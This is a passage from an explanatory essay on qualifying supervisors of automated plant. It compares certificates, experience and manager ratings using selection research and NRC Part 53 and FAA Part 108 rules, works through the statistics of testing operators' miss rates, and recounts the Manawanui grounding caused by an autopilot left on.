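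Supervisors also differ in how readily they trust anybody. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a review of research on trainee doctors, describes supervisors ranging from micromanagers, who hand over very little, to minimalists, who leave trainees almost entirely alone. An operator's authorisation could therefore depend on which kind of manager was on duty.

The usual reply is to have several assessors, who write down their views before they hear each other's. One manager's favourite then has to convince people with no reason to favour him. Kleijer and colleagues recommend team decisions where the stakes are high, but they only speculate that discussion reduces bias, and it is unlikely to reduce it much if every member of the team socialises with the same candidate. In Canada, the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons goes further and forbids committees to use impressions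 that nobody had documented beforehand. This rule excludes gossip, along with the unwritten knowledge that made colleagues worth asking.

Groups may also suppress doubts once they are leaning towards a decision. Kahneman and Klein both favour a remedy that Klein calls a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member spends two minutes writing down why. A committee about to authorise an operator could do the same by imagining that he had failed to save the plant. A member who would never have objected to a popular colleague might then write that the colleague is slow to ask for help.

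Staffing pressure is harder to remove. According to *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees*, supervisors often make everyday entrustment decisions implicitly, guided by what the service needs. When a hospital is short of doctors, supervisors may judge trainees ready for work they would not otherwise give them. Committees avoid some of this pressure by deciding before there is a gap to fill, as do examinations held in advance. When a decision can't be made in advance, requiring written reasons helps. If a shift manager has to record that he chose an operator because nobody else was free, his employer at least learns that it needs more operators.

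Written reasons also help when a manager leaves. If she wrote that the operator noticed a failing level sensor in March and rang the engineer within four minutes, her successor can decide how much that is worth now. He would learn almost nothing from the word "reliable", and if she wrote nothing, he would know only that the operator is on the roster. But van Enk and ten Cate warn that assessors cannot put everything they know into words, and may be unwilling to put sensitive things on an official form. Few people would want to sign a statement that a colleague panics, so the successor may receive a file that lists mostly strengths.

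People may not trust even a full file if they never worked with the people who wrote it. Van Enk and ten Cate report that other departments and hospitals in the Netherlands do not always accept entrustment decisions made about a trainee elsewhere. A pilot who changes airlines with a type rating has less of this difficulty, because the new employer can understand what the pilot had to do to pass without knowing the examiner.

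## The case for holding the organisation or the design responsible

An examiner or a colleague can judge only the individual supervisor. They have no say over staffing, practice or the design of the controls, so some people would rather hold the company and its engineers responsible for safe supervision. One way is to make the company assure that its own staff are competent. Another is to design the plant so that safety depends less on whoever is watching it.

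### A company that assures its own staff

HSE's 2007 guidance describes a competence management system, a set of routines a company uses to make sure its staff can do their jobs. The guidance covers work on equipment such as emergency shutdown systems and remotely operated process plants. Companies don't have to follow it, but those that do will normally be doing enough to comply with the law.

HSE intends the system to make up for the loss of managers' long familiarity with their staff. It has to work even if the manager and the operator are both new. A recruit with the right technical skills may still not know how the new workplace handles safety.

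At the chemical plant, the cycle would begin long before anybody called in sick. The company lists the jobs in which a mistake could affect safety, including those that arise only in an emergency, and writes criteria for the skills, behaviour and knowledge each one needs. It selects people against the criteria, assesses them and trains them where they fall short. It then authorises them only for work they have shown they can do, with extra supervision if necessary. Supervisors, colleagues and the operators themselves then watch for signs of slipping competence, and the company reassesses each person before the last assessment expires. It also audits the whole system and revises the criteria when new equipment or a reorganisation changes the job.

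The monitoring exists because experienced people can stop noticing their own limits. In HSE's account, a beginner does not know what she cannot do, finds out during training, and eventually does the job well out of habit. Working by habit, she may not notice that the technology has changed or that she has picked up bad practices. This could easily have happened to the man with ten years at the plant, so his length of service would not show that he is still competent.

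His colleague's certificate would not settle the question either. HSE tells companies to use certificates as evidence in their own assessment, not as a replacement for it. The assessor should ask whether she took the test straight after the training, because it may then show only what she could remember that week. They should also ask how far the test covered behaviour in real situations, and whether it included the abnormal events that matter at this plant.

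HSE's system seems a sensible mixture of certification and judgement, and it also applies to the people who run the company, including managers who mainly make financial decisions. HSE wants a director to take responsibility for this side of safety. When an operator performs badly, the company has to look for causes beyond the operator, such as commercial pressure to cut corners or a missed training date. HSE also wants staff to be able to refuse work for which nobody has assessed them. The man with ten years' experience could then turn down the night shift, and the company would have to find another way to cover it.

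Britain's nuclear industry applies a similar idea under the name SQEP, short for suitably qualified and experienced personnel. HSE refers the industry to Condition 12 of the nuclear site licence for the detailed requirements. The condition requires the company to ensure that only such personnel do work that may affect safety and, where appropriate, to appoint "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise operations. The regulator licenses the company, which authorises the operators, whereas American operators hold personal licences under Part 55.

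SQEP requires both qualifications and experience, so neither candidate for the night shift clearly meets it. She is short of experience, and he has no qualification for the console. The word "suitably" leaves the company to decide how much of each the job needs. It could simply count his ten years as experience, but a careful company would ask what he did in them, since four years of running the plant by hand taught him different things from six years of watching it run.

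### Reactors that do not rely on their operators

HSE also advises companies to consider ways of depending less on competence. Part 53, an American rule for new reactors, takes this idea much further. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published it on 30 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*.

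Companies can choose Part 53 instead of the older rules, which assume a reactor cooled by ordinary water. NRC (2026) announced that designers of other kinds of reactor would no longer have to ask for exemptions, and that licensing could become much quicker and cheaper. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, an analysis from an American think tank, makes a similar case for the rule, arguing that the older rules both burdened these designs and fitted them poorly.

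eCFR's *Part 53* (2026) divides plants by whether they need people to bring an accident under control. A "self-reliant-mitigation" plant has to meet five conditions:

- It stays within the safety limits without counting on anyone to act during an accident.
- The company's risk analysis confirms this for the events it examines.
- No function that safety requires depends on a human action in the safety case.
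- The features that respond to an accident are ones that no credible human error can disable, and they need no manual help when equipment fails.
- The plant has adequate layers of backup protection without any important human action.

If a plant does not meet all five, its operators need individual licences.

Automation alone does not qualify a plant to run without individually licensed operators. One commenter asked the NRC to include digital software and controls among the features that can satisfy the condition on human error. In its replies to public comments, the NRC refused because it wanted highly robust protection, such as an inherent property of the design (NRC, 2026). It said the key question is whether the plant relies on the operator for safety, however autonomous the plant is. A reactor that runs entirely on software would therefore still need individually licensed operators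 if somebody had to step in when the software failed.

Self-reliant plants have "generally licensed reactor operators" instead. eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* (2026) grants the licence in advance, without an application, to anyone the plant employs in a post that may involve handling the controls, as long as that person observes the conditions. The company must still train and examine people before giving them such a post.

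Part 53 contains rules for both kinds of operator, which differ as follows:

| | Individually licensed | Generally licensed |
|---|---|---|
| **Grant of the licence** | NRC decides on each application | Automatic for qualified people in the post |
| **First examination** | Company writes it; NRC approves it in advance and may run it | Company writes and runs it; NRC may attend |
| **Retest** | At least every 24 months | At an interval set in the company's approved programme |
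| **Waiving an examination** | NRC decides | Company decides, under its approved programme |
| **Medical examination** | Every two years | No comparable requirement |
| **End of the licence** | After six years, or sooner if the holder leaves or no longer needs it | When the holder leaves the post |

The company trains and tests generally licensed operators and keeps their records, but the NRC retains some control. Under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* (2026), the company must get the NRC's approval for its training and examination programmes before using them. NRC staff may inspect the records, which include candidates' answers, the marking and any extra training in weak areas. The NRC can also demand information from an individual operator and suspend that person's licence.

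The company must keep these records for as long as the operator works at the plant, not only until the next renewal as under Part 55, so an inspector could trace a slow decline.

### Objections to the new class of operator

One commenter opposed the new class and thought its members should hold a licence and meet medical standards similar to those for other reactor operators. The NRC replied that they do hold a licence, although nobody issues it to them individually. It considered lighter medical rules reasonable because these operators are not expected to help carry out the plant's safety functions.

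The same commenter worried that staffing plans specific to each plant would make it harder for states and the public to understand what a company had promised. The NRC answered that the plans have to vary because the reactors differ, and that the plans will be public.

Other commenters thought the NRC was still asking too much. One called the simulator requirements overly burdensome when safety does not depend on the operators' actions. Another wanted to drop the requirements to submit a yearly list of operators' names and to keep examination answers, which the US Navy does not keep. The NRC retained all three requirements. It wanted the list so that it could tell who held a licence without visiting the plant, and it needed the answers for audits.

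Another commenter wanted the NRC to accept a company's certification of its operators. The NRC replied that the Atomic Energy Act requires it to set uniform conditions for operators' licences, so it cannot let each company invent its own process. In practice the two positions are fairly close, since the company already does the training, testing and marking. The NRC's main safeguards are that it approves the method beforehand and can remove an operator afterwards.

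One commenter proposed counting a plant as self-reliant if it needed no human action for a fixed period, such as 72 hours, which would have let more plants use the new operators. The NRC refused because the design must reach a defined end state without human action, however long that takes.

### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

American aviation rules may soon shift responsibility from the individual to the company too. Most commercial drones now fly under Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules. The pilot or a network of observers must keep the drone in view throughout the flight unless the FAA grants an individual waiver, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In August 2025, the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration proposed a second set of rules, Part 108, which would make flights beyond sight routine. Knobbe Martens'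 *Proposed FAA rule to allow drone operations beyond visual line of sight* lists package delivery, agriculture and aerial surveying among the uses it would cover.

AirData's *Part 108*, a guide from a drone-software company, describes Part 107 as rules for individual pilots and Part 108 as rules for organisations. The proposed Part 108 would still give duties to named people. The company would appoint an operations supervisor to be responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators to oversee the flights.

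These rules are not final, and the division of duties could still change. The FAA sent its final version for White House review on 10 July 2026, and Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that its contents were not yet public. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the review was still going on as of 3 December, with a deadline that month.

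When a company is responsible as a whole, everybody in it can assume somebody else is dealing with a problem. Naming a supervisor guards against this. A commenter on Part 53 wanted similar protection at nuclear plants, with one manager on each shift who had authority over everything that happened there. The NRC thought this too restrictive for a rule meant to cover many kinds of plant. A named role can also be misused. If a flight coordinator misses a failing drone because the company gave her too many to watch, her name on the form makes it easier to blame her than whoever set the workload.

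### If the design claim is wrong

A self-reliant reactor may still turn out to need its operator, because the company's risk analysis, like Bainbridge's simulators, covers only the events that somebody thought to examine. The company trains and examines the operator for a job in which, according to that analysis, safety does not depend on anything she does. If the company is wrong about what the plant needs from her, it has probably also failed to teach her how to provide it. A single error would then weaken both the design and the operator, although each is supposed to make up for the other's failings.

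eCFR's text does give her some help. She must be able to start a shutdown immediately from where she is, and the company must have trained her to read the plant's data and evaluate an emergency. Someone with engineering expertise has to be available to the shift for situations that procedures and training do not cover. The company must also learn from operating experience and make sure that the design continues to meet the five conditions.

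In an emergency, the company may depart from its licence if this is needed immediately to protect the public and no action the licence allows would clearly be enough. An operator must approve the departure first, and at a self-reliant plant a generally licensed operator can give that approval. Giving these operators such a serious decision is hard to reconcile with the NRC's view that they have minimal effect on safety.

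How much her lighter qualification matters depends largely on how quickly an accident develops. The commenter who proposed the time limit argued that accidents develop much more slowly in advanced reactors than in older ones. If so, she may have hours or days to call in people who understand the fault, and her skill at the controls matters less than it would in an aircraft with no working engines. An individually licensed operator might not recognise an unforeseen fault any sooner, since no examiner could have tested her on it. But the licensed operator would have trained for a job that includes stepping in during an accident, and some of that practice would probably help with an unforeseen one.

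The case for relying on design is therefore stronger for a reactor that stays cool because of its physical properties than for one that depends on its designers having anticipated a long list of faults. The NRC's refusal to count software as an inherent protection fits this distinction. But the rule took effect only in April 2026, far too recently to show how often such claims are wrong.

### If the company is short of staff

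A company that assesses its own staff can face the same temptation as a shift manager, on a larger scale, to pass candidates because it needs them on the roster. HSE asks for impartial assessors and safeguards against conflicts of interest, but an internal assessor works for the same employer as the candidate and knows the roster is short-staffed. Failing someone may mean months of overtime for colleagues the assessor knows well.

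Part 53 adds to this pressure. The company must maintain the staffing in the plan that the NRC approved, and at a self-reliant plant the plan must provide enough generally licensed operators to monitor the reactors continually. If several operators resign, the company breaks the rules by leaving their posts empty, and also by filling them with people who have not qualified. The proper answers are to have trained spare operators in advance or to tell the NRC about the shortage. A cheaper one is to pass somebody who is nearly ready. The company marks the examination, and under its approved programme it may be able to waive the examination altogether. (The NRC intends waivers for people who have held a licence before and have already shown that they can run a plant safely.)

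HSE's guidance offers some protection because it puts one competent person with senior authority in charge of the whole system. That person can report a shortage to the directors, which a training officer might not dare to do. HSE also recommends audits, and an auditor might notice that assessments became more lenient when recruitment was poor. But the company can ignore its auditor, and an operator's right to refuse work gives little protection if she believes she will lose her next promotion by using it.

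Individual licensing does not remove the problem, since companies do much of the examining there too. However, the NRC sees each candidate's marked examination before it grants a licence, so a company short of operators cannot decide alone who runs the reactor. With general licences, the NRC approves the programme and has to look for problems afterwards. An inspector could compare pass rates and waivers before and after a wave of resignations, or read the answers of people who barely passed, but by then those people might have been running the reactor for months. The NRC would have learned from the company's yearly list who had joined and left, but not how well the new operators had done.

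## What predicts good supervision: certificates, experience and managers' ratings compared

Anyone who puts a person at a console is predicting that this person will cope when the automation fails. Psychologists who study hiring have compared many such predictions with how well employees did their jobs, and medical researchers have done the same with doctors. Few of the people they studied spent the working day watching automatic controls, so applying the results to operators takes some care.

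### Tests, interviews and years in the job

Hiring researchers express accuracy as a validity coefficient, the correlation between people's scores on a measure and their job performance. It is 0 if the scores are no guide to performance and 1 if they predict it perfectly. Suppose an employer uses a test with a validity of 0.40 and picks the higher scorer of two random people. If scores and performance follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the employer will pick the better performer about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

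In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recalculated the validity of common selection methods from existing meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Their 2023 paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compared the new figures with Schmidt and Hunter's much-cited 1998 summary. The table gives the figures for the five methods closest to the choices in a control room. The fourth column gives a low-end value that validity should exceed in about nine settings out of ten. The last column converts the 2022 average into the choice between two people.

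| Measure | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low-end value | Picks the better of two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

In a work sample, the candidate does part of the job while an assessor watches. Of the methods compared here, it is the closest to a simulator exercise. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same planned questions and marks the answers in the same way. A foreman who quizzes a candidate at the console before the shift is conducting an unstructured interview.

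Years in the job predict performance little better than chance, so ten years of experience is weak evidence that an operator is good. But this figure doesn't distinguish years spent running the plant by hand from years spent watching it run. About 80% of the studies behind these meta-analyses also tested people who already had the job. Experience may matter a great deal in the first two years and very little between the eighth and the twelfth.

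The best predictors were all specific to the job. Sackett and colleagues conclude that employers usually do better by analysing a job and testing candidates on samples of the work than by measuring general qualities such as intelligence or personality. This supports how American reactor companies write their examinations, which they base on a list of the tasks licensed operators perform.

Validity varies a lot around these averages, though. For structured interviews it typically runs from 0.18 to 0.66, and Sackett and colleagues suspect that some of this variation comes from how well each employer designed the interviews. They also cite a review of assessment centres, where candidates work through a series of job-like exercises. It found that ratings predicted performance better when psychologists and managers assessed candidates together than when either group did so alone. Two centres could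 both comply with the British tables for remote ship operators even if one's test predicted performance several times as well as the other's.

### The dispute over the corrections

Most of the fall between 1998 and 2022 comes from a change in statistical method. If a company hires only people who score above 80 on a test, its employees' scores all lie between 80 and 100. Differences that small may have little to do with performance, even if the test rightly excluded people who scored 30. Researchers call this range restriction. To estimate how well the test would work among all applicants, they raise the correlation between scores and performance by a correction factor.

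The correction factors came mainly from studies that tested applicants and followed them into the job. Researchers then applied the same factors to studies of existing employees. Employers had usually hired these people by some other method, so the range of their scores was hardly restricted. Sackett and colleagues concluded that this practice had inflated many of the published figures, and they left the correction out wherever they saw no sound basis for it.

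*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) describes conditions under which range restriction can matter among existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree that such conditions exist but consider them rare. In their calculations, the effect was large when the test correlated above 0.70 with the employer's original selection method and the employer had hired no more than one applicant in ten. They think it implausible that the average study met these conditions.

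Reactor operators may come closer to those conditions than most employees, because nobody normally gets the job without passing an examination based on the work. A researcher who compared licensed operators' exam marks with their later performance would have no data on anyone who failed, so the correlation might be tiny and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the examination was useless. The dispute hardly matters for years of experience, which were a weak predictor even with the old corrections.

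### How far supervisors agree

These figures concern overall job performance, which researchers most often measure by asking the employee's manager. A test with high validity therefore largely predicts what managers will think. An operator who writes tidy logs and gets on with the rest of the shift could earn an excellent rating without anyone finding out how he handles a failure.

Managers also disagree with each other. Viswesvaran and colleagues (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, pooled studies in which two managers rated the same employee's overall performance, and found an average correlation of 0.52. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, two managers would agree about two times in three on which of two operators was better.

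*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), which covers 132 samples, gives a higher figure, 0.65 overall and 0.68 for jobs outside management. At that level, raters would agree nearly three times in four.

In the 1996 review, supervisors agreed with each other more than an employee's peers did, so the opinion of the rest of the shift may be a less reliable guide than that of the managers. Raters were also always more consistent with themselves than with each other. A manager who has thought highly of an operator for years may therefore feel that his view has been confirmed, even though another manager would have held a different view just as steadily.

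If three supervisors rate an operator separately and their errors are unrelated, averaging their ratings raises the reliability from 0.65 to about 0.85. The gain is smaller if they have all heard the same story about him. Even complete agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because three managers who have only seen an operator on quiet nights don't know how he copes with a fault.

### Combining the evidence

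A manager with a test result, a few ratings and a work history has to combine them into a decision. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, examines whether people do this better than a formula. It covers 17 studies, with 25 samples of employees or students, that compared experts' predictions with a formula's, based on the same kinds of information. The formula could be as simple as adding up the scores.

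The formula's predictions of job performance had an average validity of 0.44, compared with 0.28 for the experts' predictions. In the two-person choice, the formula would pick the better performer 65% of the time and the experts 59%. The formula did better in all nine samples that measured job performance, although the experts knew the job and the organisation and in many cases had more information than the formula used. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer that hires three applicants in ten can lose about a quarter of the selection system's benefit by relying on judgement. The gap was smaller for promotion, at 0.42 against 0.36. Under the strictest statistical assumptions, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes they examined.

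Their explanation is that experts gather information well but weigh it inconsistently. A manager may count a poor simulator result heavily against one candidate but excuse it in another because that candidate interviewed well. In earlier research, even a formula fitted to an expert's past decisions predicted better than the expert did, because it applied the expert's usual weights every time.

Colleagues could still contribute a lot by rating how an operator runs handovers, questions odd readings and asks for help. The company could then combine those ratings with the simulator result, using a rule it had fixed beforehand. Kuncel and colleagues suggest letting several experts set the weights where an employer has too few past cases to calculate them. Kahneman and Klein were stricter and wanted a body of similar past cases before a formula replaced human judgement. This disagreement matters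 a good deal for a new remote operation centre. None of the nine samples tested whether a formula can predict how someone handles a rare failure, and experts who have never seen one may choose the wrong weights and then apply them consistently to every operator.

A formula also omits anything its designers didn't think of, such as how long the best-qualified operator has been awake. The findings suggest that managers who override a formula usually make its predictions worse. But in a control room, wrongly approving an operator is more serious than wrongly rejecting one. A company could therefore let managers reject operators the formula had passed, which might require some overtime, but not approve those it had failed.

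### What happened to doctors' patients

In medicine, researchers can measure success by counting deaths instead of relying on managers' opinions. At the end of their training, American specialists in internal medicine receive ratings, called milestones, from their training programme. They can also take a certification examination set by the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM). *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared both with the outcomes of the doctors' hospital patients.

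ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) reports on a study of half a million hospital stays and nearly 7,000 newly trained doctors. Patients whose doctors had scored higher in the examination were less likely to die or to return to hospital. The training programmes' ratings of the doctors had no such link with outcomes. This is unusually direct evidence for examinations over the opinion of people who have worked with the candidate. However, ABIM runs the examination and so has an interest in the result, and a study of this kind cannot prove that the knowledge tested kept patients alive.

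Ratings predicted better when the outcome was something supervisors could easily see. In *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (2025), Chen, Mylod and colleagues followed 1,349 doctors into their first year of working unsupervised. Those rated higher for professionalism and communication also got better patient reviews for their behaviour and communication. This fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions and supports trusting a shift manager's ratings of routine work.

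The finding about examinations is harder to apply to control rooms. Hospital doctors use their medical knowledge with every patient, so a gap in it soon affects someone. Operators may go years without using their knowledge of control system failures, and may have forgotten it by the time they need it. The finding is therefore a good reason to test operators' knowledge, but not to rely on test scores from several years ago.

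Length of experience looks worse in medicine than in the hiring research. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*, reviewed 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their age or years in practice:

| Result as years in practice or age increased | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Worse on every outcome | 32 |
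| Worse on some outcomes, no difference on others | 13 |
| Better at first, then worse | 2 |
| No difference | 13 |
| Better on some outcomes, no difference on others | 1 |
| Better on every outcome | 1 |

All 12 evaluations that tested knowledge found that longer-serving doctors knew less. Most of the others checked whether doctors followed current standards for diagnosis or treatment. Only seven looked at what happened to patients. The strongest of these covered 39,007 heart attack patients. It found that deaths rose by 0.5% for every year since the doctor graduated, but the margin of error was wide enough that the true effect could have been close to zero.

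Choudhry and colleagues suggest that doctors' knowledge goes out of date as medicine advances. This is hard to confirm because several things change together as doctors age, and researchers can rarely separate their effects. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a later review, points out that an older doctor may have a poorer memory, have forgotten things since medical school, have learned standards that have since changed, and have narrowed her practice to one specialty. She has also seen more patients, which can help or harm her performance.

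Newer findings are more mixed. *Physician age and patient outcomes*, a systematic review, found more complications with younger surgeons in some studies, while limited data on non-surgical care suggested fewer deaths with younger doctors. One possible explanation is that manual skill keeps improving with practice while textbook knowledge goes out of date, but the studies used different age limits and are hard to compare. *Perceptions of Clinical Experience and Scientific Evidence in Medical Decision Making*, a Swedish survey, cites evidence that patients fare worse with first-year hospital doctors than with those who have more than two years' experience, and that they also fare worse with hospital doctors aged 40 and over.

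If control rooms are similar, requiring a minimum period of experience makes sense, but extra years add little unless the operator keeps learning. They may add even less than in medicine, because an operator with ten years at a reliable plant may have dealt with only a handful of failures, while a doctor with ten years' practice has treated thousands of patients.

### Fading skills and automation complacency

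Bainbridge expected manual skill to fade when operators stop using it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator while varying how much automation they could use. Their aircraft control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

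The study included only sixteen pilots, and flying an airliner differs from steadying a chemical process, but it suggests what to check in someone who has spent six years monitoring. The older candidate may still be able to bring a temperature back to its target by hand. It is less certain that he could work out what the plant was doing if half his displays were wrong, and a test of manual control alone would not show whether he could.

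An operator with fresh skills still has to notice when something is wrong. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on automation complacency, which appears mainly when other tasks compete with monitoring for attention. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

A certificate or ten years of service therefore gives little protection against complacency. This finding supports holding the company or the designer responsible, since the company decides how many other jobs the operator has to do while watching the console. An organisation that responds to every missed alarm with more training might do better to spend the money on something else.

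A related problem is automation bias, in which people accept an automated answer without checking it properly. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with help from an AI system. This figure does not measure how often they were wrong, or whether they would have done better without the help. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that outsiders can observe only whether a company followed procedure, such as assigning and training an overseer, and that this is a poor guide to whether the overseer could really overrule the system.

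Ordinary tests have trouble detecting complacency because they measure maximum performance, which Sackett and colleagues distinguish from typical performance. Maximum performance is what people can do when they are trying their hardest. In research for the US Army in the 1980s, for example, soldiers did tasks such as repairing a broken radio while an observer ticked off the steps, and most soldiers will make a real effort for that long. Typical performance is what people do on average over weeks or months, and it depends much more on how hard they usually try. Repairing the plant's controls when they fail calls for something like maximum performance, but noticing the failure at the end of a month of quiet nights depends on typical performance.

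### How many failures an operator has to catch

A company that wants direct evidence can count how many failures an operator catches. The miss rate is the share of failures the operator does not catch in time. If the true miss rate is p and the failures are independent, the operator's chance of catching all n of them is (1 − p)^n.

Suppose the company wants to rule out a miss rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. It must test the operator on enough failures that someone who misses 5% of them would have at most a 5% chance of catching them all. For n failures that chance is 0.95^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 59, where it is 4.8%. The operator therefore has to catch 59 failures in a row.

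If the operator faces three real failures a year, this takes about 20 years. With six simulated failures in each session, it takes ten sessions. The same calculation gives these figures for other miss rates:

| Miss rate to rule out | Failures caught without a miss | At three real failures a year | At six simulated failures a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 | About 5 years | 3 sessions |
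| 10% or more | 29 | About 10 years | 5 sessions |
| 5% or more | 59 | About 20 years | 10 sessions |
| 1% or more | 299 | About 100 years | 50 sessions |

Failures are likely to be less frequent at the real plant. If it has three a year in total and four crews share the shifts, the older candidate would have faced four or five in his six years of monitoring. Even if he caught all five, that would rule out only a miss rate of about 45% or more. Someone who misses two failures in every five would still have an 8% chance of catching all five, and if he did, his colleagues could not tell him from a better supervisor by the record alone.

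Requiring a perfect run also makes it easy for a good operator to fail. One who misses only one failure in a hundred has a 45% chance of missing at least one out of 59. If the company allows one miss, it needs 93 failures to reach the same conclusion, which would take 31 years at the plant or 16 sessions on the simulator. It has to choose the rule before the test begins, because if it restarts the count after each miss, a poor operator who keeps trying will eventually get a perfect run.

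The company can learn about its operators as a group much faster. If 20 operators each face three failures a year, it has 60 results after one year. Catching all 60 would be good evidence that the group's average miss rate is below 5%, and therefore that the alarms, staffing and training work reasonably well together. It wouldn't show that each operator is good enough, because a weak one could have been lucky three times, and the company may never see enough real failures to judge one person.

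Simulators make it practical to test operators individually, but the reliability of the results depends on which faults are simulated. Six repeats of the same stuck valve do not count as six independent failures, because an operator who recognises the first will probably recognise the rest. The simulated faults also have to resemble those the plant will produce, including how often they occur and how faint their first signs are. Spreading the sessions over several years would introduce another error, because the operator may become less sharp over that time.

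The largest weakness is that people in a simulator expect failures. Suppose an operator misses 2% of faults when she is waiting for them and 20% on an ordinary night shift. She has a 30% chance of catching all 59 in the simulator, and if she does, the company will conclude that her miss rate is below 5%, which is true only in the simulator. More sessions of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of her miss rate when she expects faults, but wouldn't show how many she misses on the night shift.

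A company could instead hide simulated faults in ordinary shifts, at times the operator cannot predict. Reaching 59 faults at one a month would take almost five years. The company could settle for ruling out a miss rate of 20% or more, which would take 14 faults over 14 months. Operators might become more alert because a test could come at any time, but if the company kept the tests going, that alertness would be part of their normal work.

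### Choosing between the two candidates

For tonight's shift, the younger operator's certificate is the better evidence that an operator knows how the control system fails and can respond when paying attention. It would be stronger evidence if she had passed last month and had faced several unfamiliar faults. Her colleague's ten years of experience are weak evidence on their own, and somebody should check on the simulator whether he can still diagnose a fault.

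The manager should also ask several people on the shift, separately, how each candidate handles routine work. He or she should give much less weight to their confidence that the older man would save the plant in an emergency.

If the manager has an hour before the shift, the best use of it is probably to test both candidates on the same two or three unfamiliar faults on the simulator and mark them against the same list. Three faults are far too few to establish a miss rate, but they could expose a serious gap in either candidate's knowledge. The manager can also reduce the risk of complacency by relieving the chosen operator of other work that night.

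## The loss of HMNZS Manawanui: an autopilot left on and a missing endorsement

On the evening of 5 October 2024 the Royal New Zealand Navy's survey ship HMNZS Manawanui ran onto a reef in Samoa. It sank the next day, the first ship the navy had lost since the Second World War, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Court of Inquiry Identifies Training in Loss of Survey Vessel* (2025). All 75 people on board survived.

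Of the two officers running the bridge, one had been aboard for five months and held the endorsement for this ship. The officer supervising him had been aboard for 16 months but had no endorsement.

### From the failed turn to the reef

The navy set up a court of inquiry, which can investigate but cannot find anyone guilty, and released its final report in April 2025. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructs the evening mainly from the ship's data recorder, which stored the voices on the bridge and the crew's engine commands.

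The ship was mapping uncharted water close to the reef before a meeting of Commonwealth leaders. Two azimuth thrusters, propeller units that swivel under the hull, drove and steered it. An officer could control them by hand or let the autopilot hold a heading. While the autopilot was on, moving the thruster controls would not turn the ship.

At 18:11 the ship turned, under manual control, onto a heading towards land. Judging by how the thrusters moved, somebody put it on autopilot about two minutes later. The officer in charge and his supervisor then discussed drills for machinery breakdowns. At 18:14:47 the officer tried to turn right, away from the reef, and the thrusters did not respond.

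He asked for a sharper angle and more power. A chart alarm went off, and nobody on the recording commented on it. When he told the supervisor that he had no steering to starboard, the supervisor suggested using the bow thruster and then turning the other way, before agreeing that they should go astern. In the published transcript, neither of them mentioned the autopilot.

By 18:17 the officer had ordered full power astern, but the thrusters were still pushing the ship ahead, so it sped up from about 6 knots to 10.7. Bainbridge had warned that operators who take over from automation may struggle to tell the original fault from the effects of their own corrections. The officer's corrections were driving the ship toward the reef, and the officer took its rising speed as more evidence that the thrusters had failed.

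The commanding officer reached the bridge at 18:17:20, and the ship struck the reef 39 seconds later. It scraped on for another 365 metres before it stuck. The crew shut the thrusters down, tried the backup controls and pushed with the bow thrusters. At 18:27:34 someone asked about taking the ship out of "auto". The crew regained control of the propulsion within seconds, but the ship was already stuck.

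The crew had 3 minutes and 12 seconds between the failed turn and the first impact. Johnsen and Park's rule of thumb allows two to ten minutes to understand an unexpected situation, so a competent crew might well have run out of time if it had to work out the problem from scratch.

The navy's navigation manual had a card of steps to follow for each emergency. The card for thruster failure is included in the New Zealand Defence Force's *Manawanui Bridge Check Off Cards* (2025). The first action is to take the ship "in hand", meaning out of autopilot, and test the thruster. If the officer still cannot steer with the thruster, the next action is to take off all thrust.

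So the crew did not need the right diagnosis. They believed the thrusters had failed, and the standard response to a thruster failure would almost certainly have cured the real problem with its first step. This is awkward for Hollnagel and Dekker's view that operators keep systems safe by improvising where procedures fall short. On Manawanui the procedure fitted, and the improvising made things worse. (The crew had planned engineering breakdown drills for that morning, but dropped them because the ship was so near the reef.)

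### Who held an endorsement

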